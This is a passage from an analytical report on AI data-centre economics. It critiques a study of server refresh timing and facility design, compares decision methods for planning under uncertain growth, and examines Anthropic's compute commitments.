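| Electricity | $20–40 per megawatt-hour | $2.1 million |
| Maintenance and software | $5,200 per server a year | $2.6 million |

Servers make up almost 80% of the total cost, so the operator's most expensive decision is when to buy new ones. Power and cooling cost $9.50 per watt, close to the figure of about $10.60 per watt for the buildings in Anthropic's debt deals. The study's electricity price is low, though. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour used for those deals, the electricity bill would be about $6 million, and old, inefficient servers would cost more to keep than the study assumes.

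The study's absolute figures are sometimes inconsistent. Its 500 servers use 70 gigawatt-hours a year, or 16 kilowatts each on average, but an H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts. Elsewhere, a fleet of 25,000 servers costs $0.3 billion a year, or $12,000 per server, but the purchase price alone comes to $75,000 per server a year. Stojkovic and colleagues say the comparisons between strategies matter more than any single dollar figure, and relying on those comparisons is the safest way to use their results.

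### From model size to number of servers

The study uses the roofline model to work out how many servers a fleet needs:

1. Use the model's design to calculate how many operations each request takes and how many bytes the chips must read.
2. Divide these by the chips' FLOP/s and memory bandwidth, and take the longer time. This gives the wait for the first token and the gap between later tokens.
3. Add requests until the wait passes 400 milliseconds or the gap passes 100 milliseconds. The highest rate within both limits is the server's goodput.
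4. Divide total demand by goodput.

A dense model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Processing a 2,000-token prompt takes 2 × 70 billion × 2,000, or 2.8 × 10^14 operations. At peak speed, eight H100s do this in 35 milliseconds, and eight A100s, the previous generation, in 112. For each token of the answer, the chips must read all 140 gigabytes, which takes about 5 milliseconds on the H100s and 9 on the A100s. The A100s are therefore about three times slower at processing prompts but less than twice as slow at writing answers.

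The predictions were within 5% of the times measured when Llama 3 models ran on real GPUs, handling eight requests at a time with 2,000 tokens each. Agents often work with far longer contexts, and their key-value caches can fill an older chip's memory. A gap of 100 milliseconds between tokens gives each user only ten tokens per second, an eighth of the speed Nesov requires. The short contexts and the slow token rate both make old chips look more useful than they would be for a service that runs agents.

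### Simulating fifteen years

The simulation runs from 2015 to 2030. It starts with 50 servers of P100 GPUs handling 100,000 requests a second, and requests grow 15% a year, to 350,000 a second in 2024. That year, the release of DeepSeek-V3 triggers a large purchase of H200s, which brings the fleet to 25,000 servers. Requests grow 3.5-fold while the number of servers grows 500-fold, so larger models must account for nearly all of the expansion.

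For each chip generation, the researchers try every service life from zero (skipping the generation) to ten years. They compare the resulting plans using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. For example, the interval between new chips can be 1, 1.5 or 2 years. Some inputs are correlated, so fast growth in model size tends to accompany fast growth in demand. Doubling the trials to 20,000 changed the average cost and its 95% interval by less than 1%, which shows that 10,000 were enough, although adding trials can't correct a badly chosen input.

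Two of the inputs look too narrow. The growth rate for requests centres on 5% a year, not 15%, and with the spread the researchers chose, only about one draw in thirty would reach 15%. They may have meant the 5% as an adjustment to the 15%, but they don't say so. Chip prices in the simulation change by between −15% and +20% per generation, which excludes rises as large as the historical average. By the study's own figures, the price of a GPU rose from about $9,000 for the P100 to $30,000 for the H100 three generations later, an average of 49% per generation.

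### How much the study expects to save

Better building design cuts TCO by 15%, better timing of server purchases by 23%, and better operation by 19%. Combining them saves up to 40%. They would save 47% if they were independent (1 − 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.81), so the savings seem to overlap somewhat.

The 19% for operation is harder to explain. Individual software techniques save 12–39% in the same study, and together they save over 60%, which is more than the supposed maximum for the entire data centre. The figures probably use different baselines, but the paper doesn't describe the difference.

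All the savings are relative to traditional practice in data centres for ordinary processors, with air cooling, Ethernet, separate power zones and a fixed server life. Few companies building AI data centres in 2026 still work like that. An operator that already uses liquid cooling and runs models at 4 bits has made part of the saving, so it should expect to save less than 40%.

### When to replace servers

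For ordinary processors, the study finds that replacing servers every five years is hard to beat. For AI servers, many other plans cost 15–20% less than the five-year cycle. The cheapest service life depends on how fast models and hardware grow:

| | Slow model growth | Linear model growth | Exponential model growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow hardware growth** | 8 years, skip generations | 8 years, skip generations | 8 years, skip generations |
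| **Linear hardware growth** | 4 years, buy new | 5 years, buy new | 4 years, skip generations |
| **Exponential hardware growth** | 4 years, buy new | 4 years, buy new | 3 years, buy new |

Service life depends much more on hardware growth than on model growth. On average, it falls from 8 years with slow hardware growth to 4.3 with linear and 3.7 with exponential growth, but stays between 5 and 5.7 years across the model growth regimes. A planner deciding how long to keep servers should therefore spend more effort on forecasting hardware than models.

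The reason follows from a rule in *CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025). Replacing working hardware pays only if buying and running the new machines costs less than running the old ones. *CEO-DC* applies the same rule to carbon emissions. At the prices above, an H100 server costs about $8,000 a year to run, while a new server at the same price costs $75,000 a year to buy and $8,000 a year to run. The new server would therefore have to do the work of about ten old ones. If server speed grew 36% a year, reaching that level would take 7.6 years. If it grew linearly by 36% of the starting speed each year, it would take about 26 years, and the old server would probably break down first.

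This calculation assumes that the operator has room for both machines. If the building has no spare power, keeping an old server also prevents the operator from installing a new one. Suppose the old server has eight GPUs, earns $3 per GPU-hour and is busy 75% of the time, so it brings in about $158,000 a year. A replacement that costs the same and draws the same power would only have to do about 1.5 times as much work as the old server to cover its purchase price. If the price of computing halved, it would have to do about twice as much work as the old server.

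In an illustrative case where performance per watt rises 40% in the first year, new chips would be twice as efficient after about 2 years on the exponential path, 2.5 years on the linear path and just over 6 years on the slow path. These differences show why a company waiting for a grid connection may replace servers that another company would keep for years. Under the CEO-DC rule, slow hardware growth also favours skipping generations, because each new chip improves too little to justify its price.

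One-year differences in the table probably aren't meaningful. With linear hardware growth, for example, the best server life falls from 5 years to 4 when model growth slows, although the study also says slower model growth makes it worth keeping servers longer.

The summary table also leaves out differences between generations. In the historical part of the simulation, the cheapest timeline replaces V100s early with A100s, keeps most generations before the B100 for more than six years, and skips Blackwell (the B100 and B200) entirely, even though the recommendation for linear growth is to buy new chips as they arrive. Skipping Blackwell looks doubtful for agents. Epoch AI's inference index, which also counts memory and links, gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100, and a speed model tested on short prompts would miss much of that gain.

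Ten of the fifteen simulated years were already over, so the optimiser had some hindsight about which generations would turn out well. *An opportunity to improve Data Center Efficiency* (Nikolaou, Gabbay and colleagues, 2025) shows how much hindsight can contribute for ordinary servers. It tried every upgrade plan for eleven servers released from 2010 onwards. The best plan kept its four servers for 1, 2, 4 and 5 years, and scored 19% better than the best fixed cycle chosen without knowledge of future servers. The score is work done divided by the product of cost and carbon emissions, so the 19% isn't purely a cost saving. Still, it suggests that part of the 23% from better refresh timing would be out of reach for someone who doesn't know how the next chip will perform.

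### Where old chips still compete

Stojkovic and colleagues measured Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on five GPUs, from the T4 and V100 to the H200. The gap between old and new chips was much smaller for small models. An A100 delivered about a third of an H100's goodput per watt with 70 billion parameters, but 82% of it with 1 billion.

How much a model slows down on older GPUs also depends on its design. On 2,000-token inputs, a 3-billion-parameter Llama ran 7.7 times slower on a V100 than on an H200. Mamba, a model of similar size that replaces attention with a step that needs less computation, ran only 3.6 times slower. A sparse Qwen3 model with 22 billion active parameters matched the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and lost less speed on older GPUs, but it needed nearly twice as much memory.

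The study also reports that A100s beat H100s by 8–23% on models of up to 8 billion parameters when goodput is divided by both power and price. That measure favours small chips. A chip with half the speed, power and price of another scores twice as high (0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2), although two of them together would match the larger chip on all three. If we remove the division by power, using 6.5 kilowatts for an A100 server and 10.2 for an H100 server, the A100 appears to do roughly a quarter less small-model work per dollar of purchase price than the H100.

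The measurements therefore support keeping A100s an operator already owns, but not buying more. Keeping them helps only if the operator has enough small-model work to fill the old servers, because eight A100s have at most 640 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what Kimi K3's parameters need.

### Power, cooling and network

The study's recommendations for the building change with the growth regime too:

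| | Slow model growth | Linear model growth | Exponential model growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow hardware growth** | Separate power zones, air, InfiniBand | Separate power zones, air, NVLink | Separate power zones, air, NVLink |
| **Linear hardware growth** | Shared power, hybrid cooling, InfiniBand | Shared power, hybrid cooling, mixed network | Shared power, liquid, mixed network |
| **Exponential hardware growth** | Shared power, liquid, InfiniBand | Shared power, hybrid cooling, InfiniBand | Shared power, hybrid cooling, mixed network |

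**Power.** A traditional data centre divides its supply among many distribution units, each feeding a group of racks. Any power left over in a group that is too small for another server is stranded capacity. If each group can supply X kilowatts and each server or rack needs Y, the stranded power is:

X − Y × (X ÷ Y, rounded down)

Larger racks leave more power stranded. Ten 1-megawatt zones can each hold only one of NVIDIA's planned 600-kilowatt racks, so 4 of the 10 megawatts go unused. If all the racks share the 10 megawatts, 16 fit and only 0.4 megawatts is left over. The study estimates that sharing power across the whole building lowers TCO by 4.2%. But one fault can then affect far more servers, and the study notes that such a layout isn't always feasible. A planner can recover some of the stranded power with zones of several megawatts.

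**Cooling.** The hybrid design cools the densest racks with liquid and the rest with air, in a ratio of about 75 to 25. It cuts total cost of ownership by 9% because liquid removes heat with less energy, although the equipment is more expensive and complex. The recommendation to use air cooling when hardware growth is slow is already out of date for new purchases, because a GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Air is an option only for operators who keep running older servers.

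**Network.** InfiniBand is a fast network for connecting servers, and NVLink is NVIDIA's much faster link between GPUs. The mixed design uses NVLink inside a server, InfiniBand within a rack and ordinary Ethernet between racks. This saves 6% compared with using an expensive fast network everywhere. If models grow faster than chips, operators have to split each model over more chips. Fast links then become more valuable, which is probably why NVLink appears in the top row.

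However, operators cannot buy a building-wide NVLink network. The study describes it as impractical and includes it only as an upper limit on performance. In practice, following this advice means buying larger scale-up systems, such as racks that link 72 or 144 GPUs.

In all six cases where hardware growth is at least linear, the cheapest building has shared power and at least some liquid cooling. The best choice of power and cooling therefore depends much less on the exact forecast than the best server lifetime does. This helps operators because they can't easily change the power and cooling after construction.

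### Software that extends a server's life

| | Slow model growth | Linear model growth | Exponential model growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow hardware growth** | All techniques | Gradual migration, quantisation | Gradual migration, quantisation |
| **Linear hardware growth** | Splitting up requests | All techniques | Gradual migration, quantisation |
| **Exponential hardware growth** | Splitting up requests, matching work to chips | Splitting up requests | All techniques |

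Gradual migration moves users to a new, larger model over time instead of all at once, so the operator doesn't have to buy a fleet of servers on release day. It produced the largest saving of any single technique. Quantisation stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Both techniques reduce the load on existing chips, so they help most when models grow faster than hardware.

If hardware performance grows faster than model size, the fleet soon contains chips with very different capabilities. The operator can then split each request, processing the prompt on new chips and generating the answer on old ones, since the speed gap between old and new chips is smaller for generation. The operator can also run small models on old GPUs and large models on new ones.

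The table is less convincing about when to omit techniques. The study's cost model leaves out the engineering work of adopting them, so it isn't clear why using two techniques would ever be better than using all of them. An operator might reasonably treat each cell as a list of what to adopt first.

### Four sudden changes

The 2026 revision tests four breaks in the trends, each in the fifth year of the simulation:

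| Change | Cheapest response | Saving over fixed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand triples, then stops growing | Expand once, then keep servers longer | 31% |
| Computation per request falls 20%, then stays level | Buy fewer servers and choose efficient ones | 43% |
| Chip performance triples, then improves slowly | Replace even fairly new servers early | 38% |
| Chip prices fall 40%, then gradually recover | Buy ahead while prices are low | 36% |

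These savings are about as large as the 40% the study reports without any shock, so they don't measure how much reacting to a shock saves. Much of the gain may come from the same improvements in buildings and software. The third case is also confusing, because the text calls the improvement "marginal" and then reports 38%.

A larger weakness is that the optimiser responds as soon as it detects a change. After demand triples, it "rapidly scales capacity", while a real operator could wait one or two years for a data centre and longer for memory chips. An operator might also need several quarters to tell a lasting jump in demand from a temporary one. The study also changes only one trend at a time, although a fall in demand would probably lower chip prices.

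### Does the advice survive a different growth rate?

The researchers also raised and lowered each trend's yearly growth rate and checked whether their baseline plan was still the cheapest:

| Trend | Still the cheapest plan up to | Still among the five cheapest up to |
|---|---|---|
| Model growth | ±45% | ±80% |
| Demand growth | ±50% | ±85% |
| Chip computing speed | ±35% | ±75% |
| Memory bandwidth and capacity | ±40% | ±80% |
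| Links between chips | ±55% | ±85% |
| Power per chip | ±45% | ±75% |
| Prices | ±50% | ±85% |

Each of these seemingly generous margins changes a rate but leaves the shape of the curve the same. Suppose a model grows linearly by half its starting size each year. Raising that rate by 45% makes the yearly increase 0.725 times the starting size. Exponential growth of 1.5x a year starts at the original pace but overtakes the 45% line in the third year and the 80% line in the fourth. The test is therefore of little use for judging what happens if growth is exponential. The three-by-three tables are a better guide, and their results differ from curve to curve.

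Those tables label growth as slow, linear or exponential but don't give the rates, which matter because over five years fast linear growth can exceed slow exponential growth. The code is public, so a planner can run it with specific rates instead of choosing a label.

The study cites Epoch AI to support its baseline assumption that hardware performance grows linearly, but Epoch AI reports constant doubling times, which means exponential growth. Computing speed that doubles every 2.3 years grows 4.5-fold in five years, while linear growth with the same first-year gain reaches 2.8-fold.

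Performance per watt may still grow linearly, since chipmakers are running out of one-off gains, but the citation doesn't support that assumption. If hardware performance grows exponentially and model size linearly, the recommended service life falls from 5 years to 4, so the error changes the refresh plan only modestly. The evidence for linear model growth is also thin, because the study cites Erdil, who described models shrinking and expected them to grow again.

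The 15% annual growth in requests comes from cloud companies' reports of 15–25% growth in AI workloads. Sales of AI computing power have recently grown about 2.5x a year, far above the top of the ±85% range, which is about 28% a year.

Faster growth makes the timing of replacement less important. If an operator's purchases of computing power grow 2.5x a year and its chips become 40% more efficient each year, machines more than four years old provide under 3% of its computing power and use about 10% of its electricity. If purchases grow only 15% a year and the operator retires nothing, machines that old provide 57% of the computing power. Replacement timing therefore matters most after a boom, when the operator has a large fleet and adds new machines too slowly to outweigh the old ones.

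**Training.** The study covers only inference. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in sync, so a few slow ones can delay the rest, and mixing chip generations is much harder than in inference. An operator could use a cluster for training for a few years and then move it to inference. The recommended lives of 3 to 8 years would cover both uses combined, but they don't determine when to switch.

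### How long operators keep servers in practice

GPUs can physically last as long as the study's slow-growth plans require. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after about nine years, and that Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. The chips still worked when they were retired. NVIDIA had ended support for the V100 in its newest software, and losing support can lead operators to retire a chip before it wears out.

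GPUs probably fail rarely enough to be kept for eight years. Zeoli calculates that operators of a University of Illinois supercomputer replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Those rates come from only six replaced cards, so the true rates could easily be several times higher, though probably still low enough for that lifespan. A widely quoted figure from Meta suggests a higher failure rate than this. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs per year, but most memory errors need only a restart.

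Meta already runs older servers beside new ones to save money and reduce its environmental impact, according to *Hardware Lifecycle-Aware Power Planning in Commercial Hyperscale Datacenters* (Li, Piga and colleagues, 2026). Its planners adjust the power budget for old hardware using daily measurements, but they have to budget for new servers before the chips exist. Because servers rarely all draw peak power at once, Meta can oversubscribe its power by about 20% on average. Oversubscription, which Meta has used for more than a decade, is one of the operating techniques that Stojkovic and colleagues recommend.

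### Depreciation and the real value of old chips

Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of AI servers over about six years in their accounts. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, they used to replace servers every three or four years, but several have since announced cycles of five or six. Microsoft has also extended the lifespans of its data centres to soften the cost of its AI expansion (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, 2026).

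Depreciating a chip over more years raises reported profit without changing how much cash the company has spent. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. He describes a dispute between the investor Michael Burry and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, while Nadella says software keeps old hardware productive. Rajgopal points out that chips can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment hasn't earned enough.

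How fast an old chip loses value depends on the growth regime. Suppose price-performance improves 30% in the first year, and the value of a chip's work falls in line with the cost of doing the same work on a new chip. Over six years of use, the chip would earn this share of its total value in the first three:

| Hardware growth | Share of value earned in the first three years |
|---|---|
| Slow | 57% |
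| Linear | 63% |
| Exponential | 69% |

Equal yearly charges assign 50% of the cost to those years, so they are a fair approximation when hardware improves slowly. When hardware improves exponentially, they leave too much of the cost for later years. A shortage can delay the loss of value. GPU rental prices rose about 30% up to May 2026, so old chips have recently been worth more than this calculation implies.

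In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) doesn't think the six-year estimates are unreasonable and is more concerned about the accounting rules. US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, even if some wear out sooner than others. And when a company changes its estimate, it adjusts only future charges. A company that buys a $375,000 server and expects it to last six years charges $62,500 a year. If it decides after three years that the server will last only four, it has to charge the remaining $187,500 in the fourth year.

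A company that moves from the slow-growth plan to the exponential one could face such a charge across much of its fleet at once. The charge shouldn't affect the decision to replace the servers, because the company has already spent the money. But lenders and shareholders will notice it, so a planner who expects to replace servers after four years should budget for a four-year life from the start.

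### When carbon emissions matter as well as cost

Carbon emissions can be a reason to replace hardware earlier. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues estimate that in many countries with medium- or high-carbon electricity, replacing machines more than four years old could cut their projected emissions by at least 75%. They also cite researchers who recommend replacing inference GPUs every two years because energy efficiency doubles every three years.

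Replacing a server reduces carbon emissions by using less electricity, but at the prices above, electricity is only about 5% of the cost of owning an AI server. An operator that minimises cost will therefore often keep a server longer than one that minimises emissions, and Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues find that current carbon incentives are too weak to eliminate this difference. On a very clean grid, keeping the old server can be better for the environment, since manufacturing a new one may cause more emissions than running the old one.

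## How to choose a plan that holds up in every growth regime

An operator who doesn't know which growth regime lies ahead can still work out what each plan would cost in every regime. Several methods use those costs to choose a plan, and they differ mainly in how much the operator must know about the future.

### An invented example

Suppose a cloud company is considering three plans for a new site. It could build a small data centre, build the small one and reserve land and power for a much larger one, or build the large one immediately. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including profit lost when customers go elsewhere. The figures are invented.

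| Cost (billions of dollars) | Slow growth | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small build | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Staged build | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Full build | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Under exponential growth, the small build is very expensive because the company has to rent capacity at shortage prices and turn customers away. The staged build does better, but its second stage still arrives late. The full build costs most under slow growth, when much of it stands empty.

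### Expected cost

A plan's expected cost is the average of its costs in the three regimes, weighted by the probability of each regime. If the regimes are equally likely, the expected cost is $3.5 billion for the small build, $2.5 billion for the staged build and $3.2 billion for the full build.

To see how much the choice depends on the probabilities, let p be the chance of exponential growth and split the rest evenly between the other two regimes:

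- Staged build: 1.7 × (1 − p) + 4.0 × p
- Full build: 3.25 × (1 − p) + 3.0 × p

The two builds have the same expected cost when p = 1.55 ÷ 2.55, or about 61%. The full build is cheaper only when p is higher. A planner who thinks exponential growth is 30% likely and one who thinks it is 55% likely should therefore both choose the staged build.

The same arithmetic gives the most that a better forecast could be worth. With a perfect forecast, the company would always pick the cheapest plan, at an average cost of $2.0 billion if the regimes are equally likely. A perfect forecast is therefore worth just under $0.5 billion, and the company shouldn't pay more than that for research or for waiting.

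Calculating expected cost requires a probability for each growth regime, and nobody has a good record of estimating those probabilities for AI. Expected cost also counts every dollar equally, so a plan with a small chance of bankrupting the company can have the lowest average cost. That makes the average a poor guide for a company that can make the bet only once.

### Minimax regret

A plan's regret in a growth regime is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that regime. The minimax regret plan is the one whose largest regret across all regimes is smallest, and finding it doesn't require knowing how probable each regime is.

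| Regret (billions of dollars) | Slow growth | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small build | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Staged build | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full build | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The staged build is the better choice by a comfortable margin, but only if the second stage arrives reasonably soon. If delays raised its cost under exponential growth above $5.5 billion, its regret under exponential growth would exceed $2.5 billion and the full build would be the better choice. A cost of $5.5 billion would also lower the probability of exponential growth above which the full build has the lower expected cost, from 61% to 38%.

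A planner should also test the plans against growth that doesn't fit any of the three curves. Suppose growth looks exponential for three years and stops just after the company has ordered the second stage. If staging then costs $3.8 billion and the other two plans cost $2.0 billion and $3.3 billion, staging has a regret of $1.8 billion, the largest of the three. It would still have the smallest maximum regret across all the regimes, but by a much smaller margin.

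Because the method ignores probabilities, a very unlikely regime can decide the result. Adding a bad plan can also change the ranking of the others. Suppose someone proposes a giant build that costs $6.0 billion under slow growth, $4.0 billion under linear growth and $1.0 billion under exponential growth, when the company could rent out spare capacity at high prices. Its largest regret is $5.0 billion, so the company would reject it. But the lowest cost under exponential growth is now $1.0 billion, which raises the staged build's largest regret to $3.0 billion. The full build's largest regret stays at $2.5 billion, so it now ranks first, although none of the original costs have changed.

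### Robust decision making

Three regimes are a crude summary of the future. Robust decision making replaces them with hundreds or thousands of computer-generated futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006). The analyst proposes a plan, runs it through all the futures, looks for clusters of futures where it does badly, and then weighs the tradeoffs of protecting the plan against them. Lempert explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that the computation is meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

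In the invented example, the analyst could vary the growth rate, the price of chips and the arrival date of the second stage. If each extra month of delay cost $0.1 billion, staging would do worse than the full build on regret when growth was exponential and the second stage arrived more than 15 months late. This finding is more useful than a single score because the company can see what to fix. For example, it could buy the transformers early or sign a contract for emergency capacity.

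The method needs a model that links each plan to its results, a range for every uncertain input and a definition of an acceptable result. If the ranges are too narrow, like the range of demand growth that Stojkovic and colleagues tested, a plan can pass in thousands of simulated futures without being tested against the one that happens, and the results won't show the gap. Planners also have to judge how seriously to take each cluster of failures, so they tend to end up estimating probabilities after all, but less explicitly.

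### Real options

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a step later. The land and power reserved in the staged build give the company an option to expand. Compared with the small build, reserving them costs $0.4 billion under slow growth but saves $0.5 billion under linear growth and $3.0 billion under exponential growth. If linear and exponential growth are equally likely, the reservation lowers the expected cost unless the probability of slow growth is above about 81%.

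A planner who expects slow growth may therefore still want to reserve power. The reservation costs little compared with the loss it prevents, so it can be worthwhile even if it is rarely used.

A building's design can also include options. Stojkovic and colleagues point out that sharing power across a larger part of the building costs more upfront but gives the operator more freedom to choose accelerators later.

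To value an option, a planner needs to know the costs of keeping it and using it, how long it lasts and how uncertain demand is. Standard finance formulas also assume that the holder can trade an asset whose price tracks the project's value, and such an asset is hard to find for demand at one data centre. A decision tree with explicit costs, like the calculation above, avoids that assumption, but the planner must again estimate probabilities.

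An option is worthless if its holder can't use it in time. For example, a company may have land ready but face a two-year wait for electrical transformers, or find that all the chips have already been sold. Lead times that lengthen as projects grow therefore reduce the value of waiting.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways extend the idea to a sequence of decisions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) developed the method for deep uncertainty and illustrated it with water management in the Rhine delta. An action reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the planner's objectives. The date this happens, called the action's sell-by date, depends on the scenario.

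The planner draws the possible sequences like a metro map, where each line is an action and each transfer station is a chance to switch. In the paper's illustrative map, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. One of the four replacements lasts only about five years, another fails in one scenario, and the remaining two last for the full hundred years.

While the plan runs, the planner monitors indicators called signposts. Each has a trigger, a value at which a prepared action begins. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish four kinds of action. For a data centre, renting generators because the grid connection is late would be defensive, since it leaves the plan unchanged. Shrinking the next building would be corrective, and building it sooner to meet extra demand would be capitalising. The fourth kind, reassessment, means reviewing the whole plan because its main assumptions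 have failed.

Sell-by dates are easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose a data centre opens 40% full, its load grows by half in the first year, and the next building takes two years:

| Growth in load | Full after | Order the next building | Load when ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9 years | 7 years after opening | 93% |
| Linear | 3 years | 1 year after opening | 60% |
| Exponential, 1.5x a year | 2.3 years | 3 months after opening | 44% |
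| Exponential, 2.5x a year | 1 year | 1 year before opening | – |

(The last row is a separate case, with faster growth from the start.) Under exponential growth, the trigger follows from a short formula:

Load at which to order = capacity ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(lead time in years)

The table also shows a problem with relying on the site's own load. The first three curves give identical loads when the site opens and again a year later. A company that orders at 44% to be safe will order within months in every regime, more than six years too early if growth is slow. Cutting the lead time to one year raises the exponential trigger to 67%, but slow growth would reach that level only about six months later than exponential growth.

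Haasnoot and colleagues say that the timing of a tipping point needs to be only roughly right, such as "in 40 to 60 years". That works for a delta, where the planner has decades to respond, but for a data centre the range of possible dates can be longer than the time available. The company can reduce this problem by splitting the next stage, so that the company buys only transformers and design work at an early trigger and commits to the building at a later one.

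The evidence that adaptive pathways produce better decisions is limited. Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method to a real planning problem but had no results from a competing plan to compare it with. They acknowledge that short-term monitoring of a single plan can't prove that a planning method works.

### Which spending can wait at a 1-gigawatt site

Staging makes sense only if the company can postpone the expensive parts. In Epoch AI's model, a grid-powered site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large US cloud company and filled with NVIDIA's GB200 racks, costs about $8.5 billion a year. The model converts purchase prices to yearly costs, including the cost of capital, by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and networks and by 0.13 for the facility.

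In the model, the equipment runs at 71% of its maximum power on average, cooling and other losses add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Total use is therefore 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.6 billion.

The other rows in the table are rougher estimates. They use the building price of $10.6 billion per gigawatt from Anthropic's debt deals and count the rest of the $8.5 billion as spending on servers and networks, although a little of that remainder pays for maintenance, staff, land and taxes.

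| Spending | Purchase price | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost | When the company must commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, with power and cooling | $10.6 billion | $1.4 billion | 16% | 1–2 years ahead, in phases |
| Servers and networks | about $27 billion | $6.5 billion | 77% | When a hall is nearly ready, if chips are available |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 7% | Mostly as the site uses it |

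Constructing buildings too early wastes much less money than buying servers too early. A gigawatt of empty buildings costs about $1.4 billion a year, while a gigawatt filled with idle servers costs nearly $8 billion a year, even without electricity. Servers and networks make up more than 70% of the purchase price, and the company can buy them last.

By waiting, the company also gets better chips. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, the same computing power costs 23% less after a year, which saves about $6 billion on this site. A company with customers waiting has to weigh that saving against a year of lost business.

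Grid connections and large transformers have the longest lead times, so they are the first things to reserve. Land is easier to resell than servers. Epoch AI doesn't depreciate land and counts as its cost only the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

The weak point is the condition in the table's second row. While memory is scarce, a company that waits to buy chips until its hall is ready may find none for sale. It can reserve part of its supply in advance, but that commits it to some of the spending it was trying to postpone.

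The site's yearly cost also depends on the growth regime. In Epoch AI's model, it is about $13 billion if servers and networks last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. The best service life depends mostly on how fast hardware improves, so a company that budgets for slow hardware growth could face nearly double the yearly cost if growth is exponential.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's filings for its public share offering show how one buyer has handled this problem. The amended filing of 2 November 2026 discloses $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

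The total depends on which contracts are included. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542–567 billion in the original October prospectus. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted up to $750 billion by including deals to lease chips. Even the November total leaves out another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

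The timing matters more than the total. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Another $381 billion, or about $117 billion a year, falls due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering companies lower prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap between what it has committed to spend and what customers have committed to pay.

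Whether Anthropic can pay therefore depends on its growth regime. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. The table projects later revenue under three assumptions: no further growth, linear growth that adds $5.4 billion every quarter, and slow growth that starts at the same pace but then flattens, following the square root of time.

| Revenue growth after the third quarter of 2026 | Revenue per dollar committed, year to September 2027 | Revenue per dollar committed, October 2027 to December 2030 |
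|---|---|---|
| None | $0.96 | $0.58 |
| Slow | $1.43 | $1.18 |
| Linear | $1.72 | $2.59 |

For comparison, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, which left it close to break-even. Its operating loss was $567 million after about $2 billion of non-cash costs for matching donations, as 吕 reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026).

Linear growth would therefore be enough for Anthropic to meet its existing commitments. Slow growth would leave very little after 2027 for staff and everything else. If the extra $150–175 billion also fell due by the end of 2030, revenue under slow growth wouldn't cover the computing bills. Without any growth, Anthropic would run short within a year unless it used its savings or raised money. It has some room because it raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq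 trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic can also get out of some of the contracts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the amount subject to conditions or termination rights at $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total. The conditions 吕 lists include a partner obtaining finance, finishing the facility and getting regulatory approval. These protect Anthropic if a supplier fails to deliver, but they would be less help if the capacity arrived on time and there were too few customers to use it. The Radar Digital article also reports Anthropic's warning that tighter finance could delay its partners' projects, shrink them or make them more expensive.

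Forlini describes two other sources of flexibility. Anthropic has built software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, so it can replace one supplier's capacity with another's. It has also begun leasing whole data centres under the Anthropic Direct programme, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Partners provide the land, power and buildings, and they bear the risk that nobody wants the site after the lease ends, since the buildings will outlast it.

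### Buying too little and buying too much

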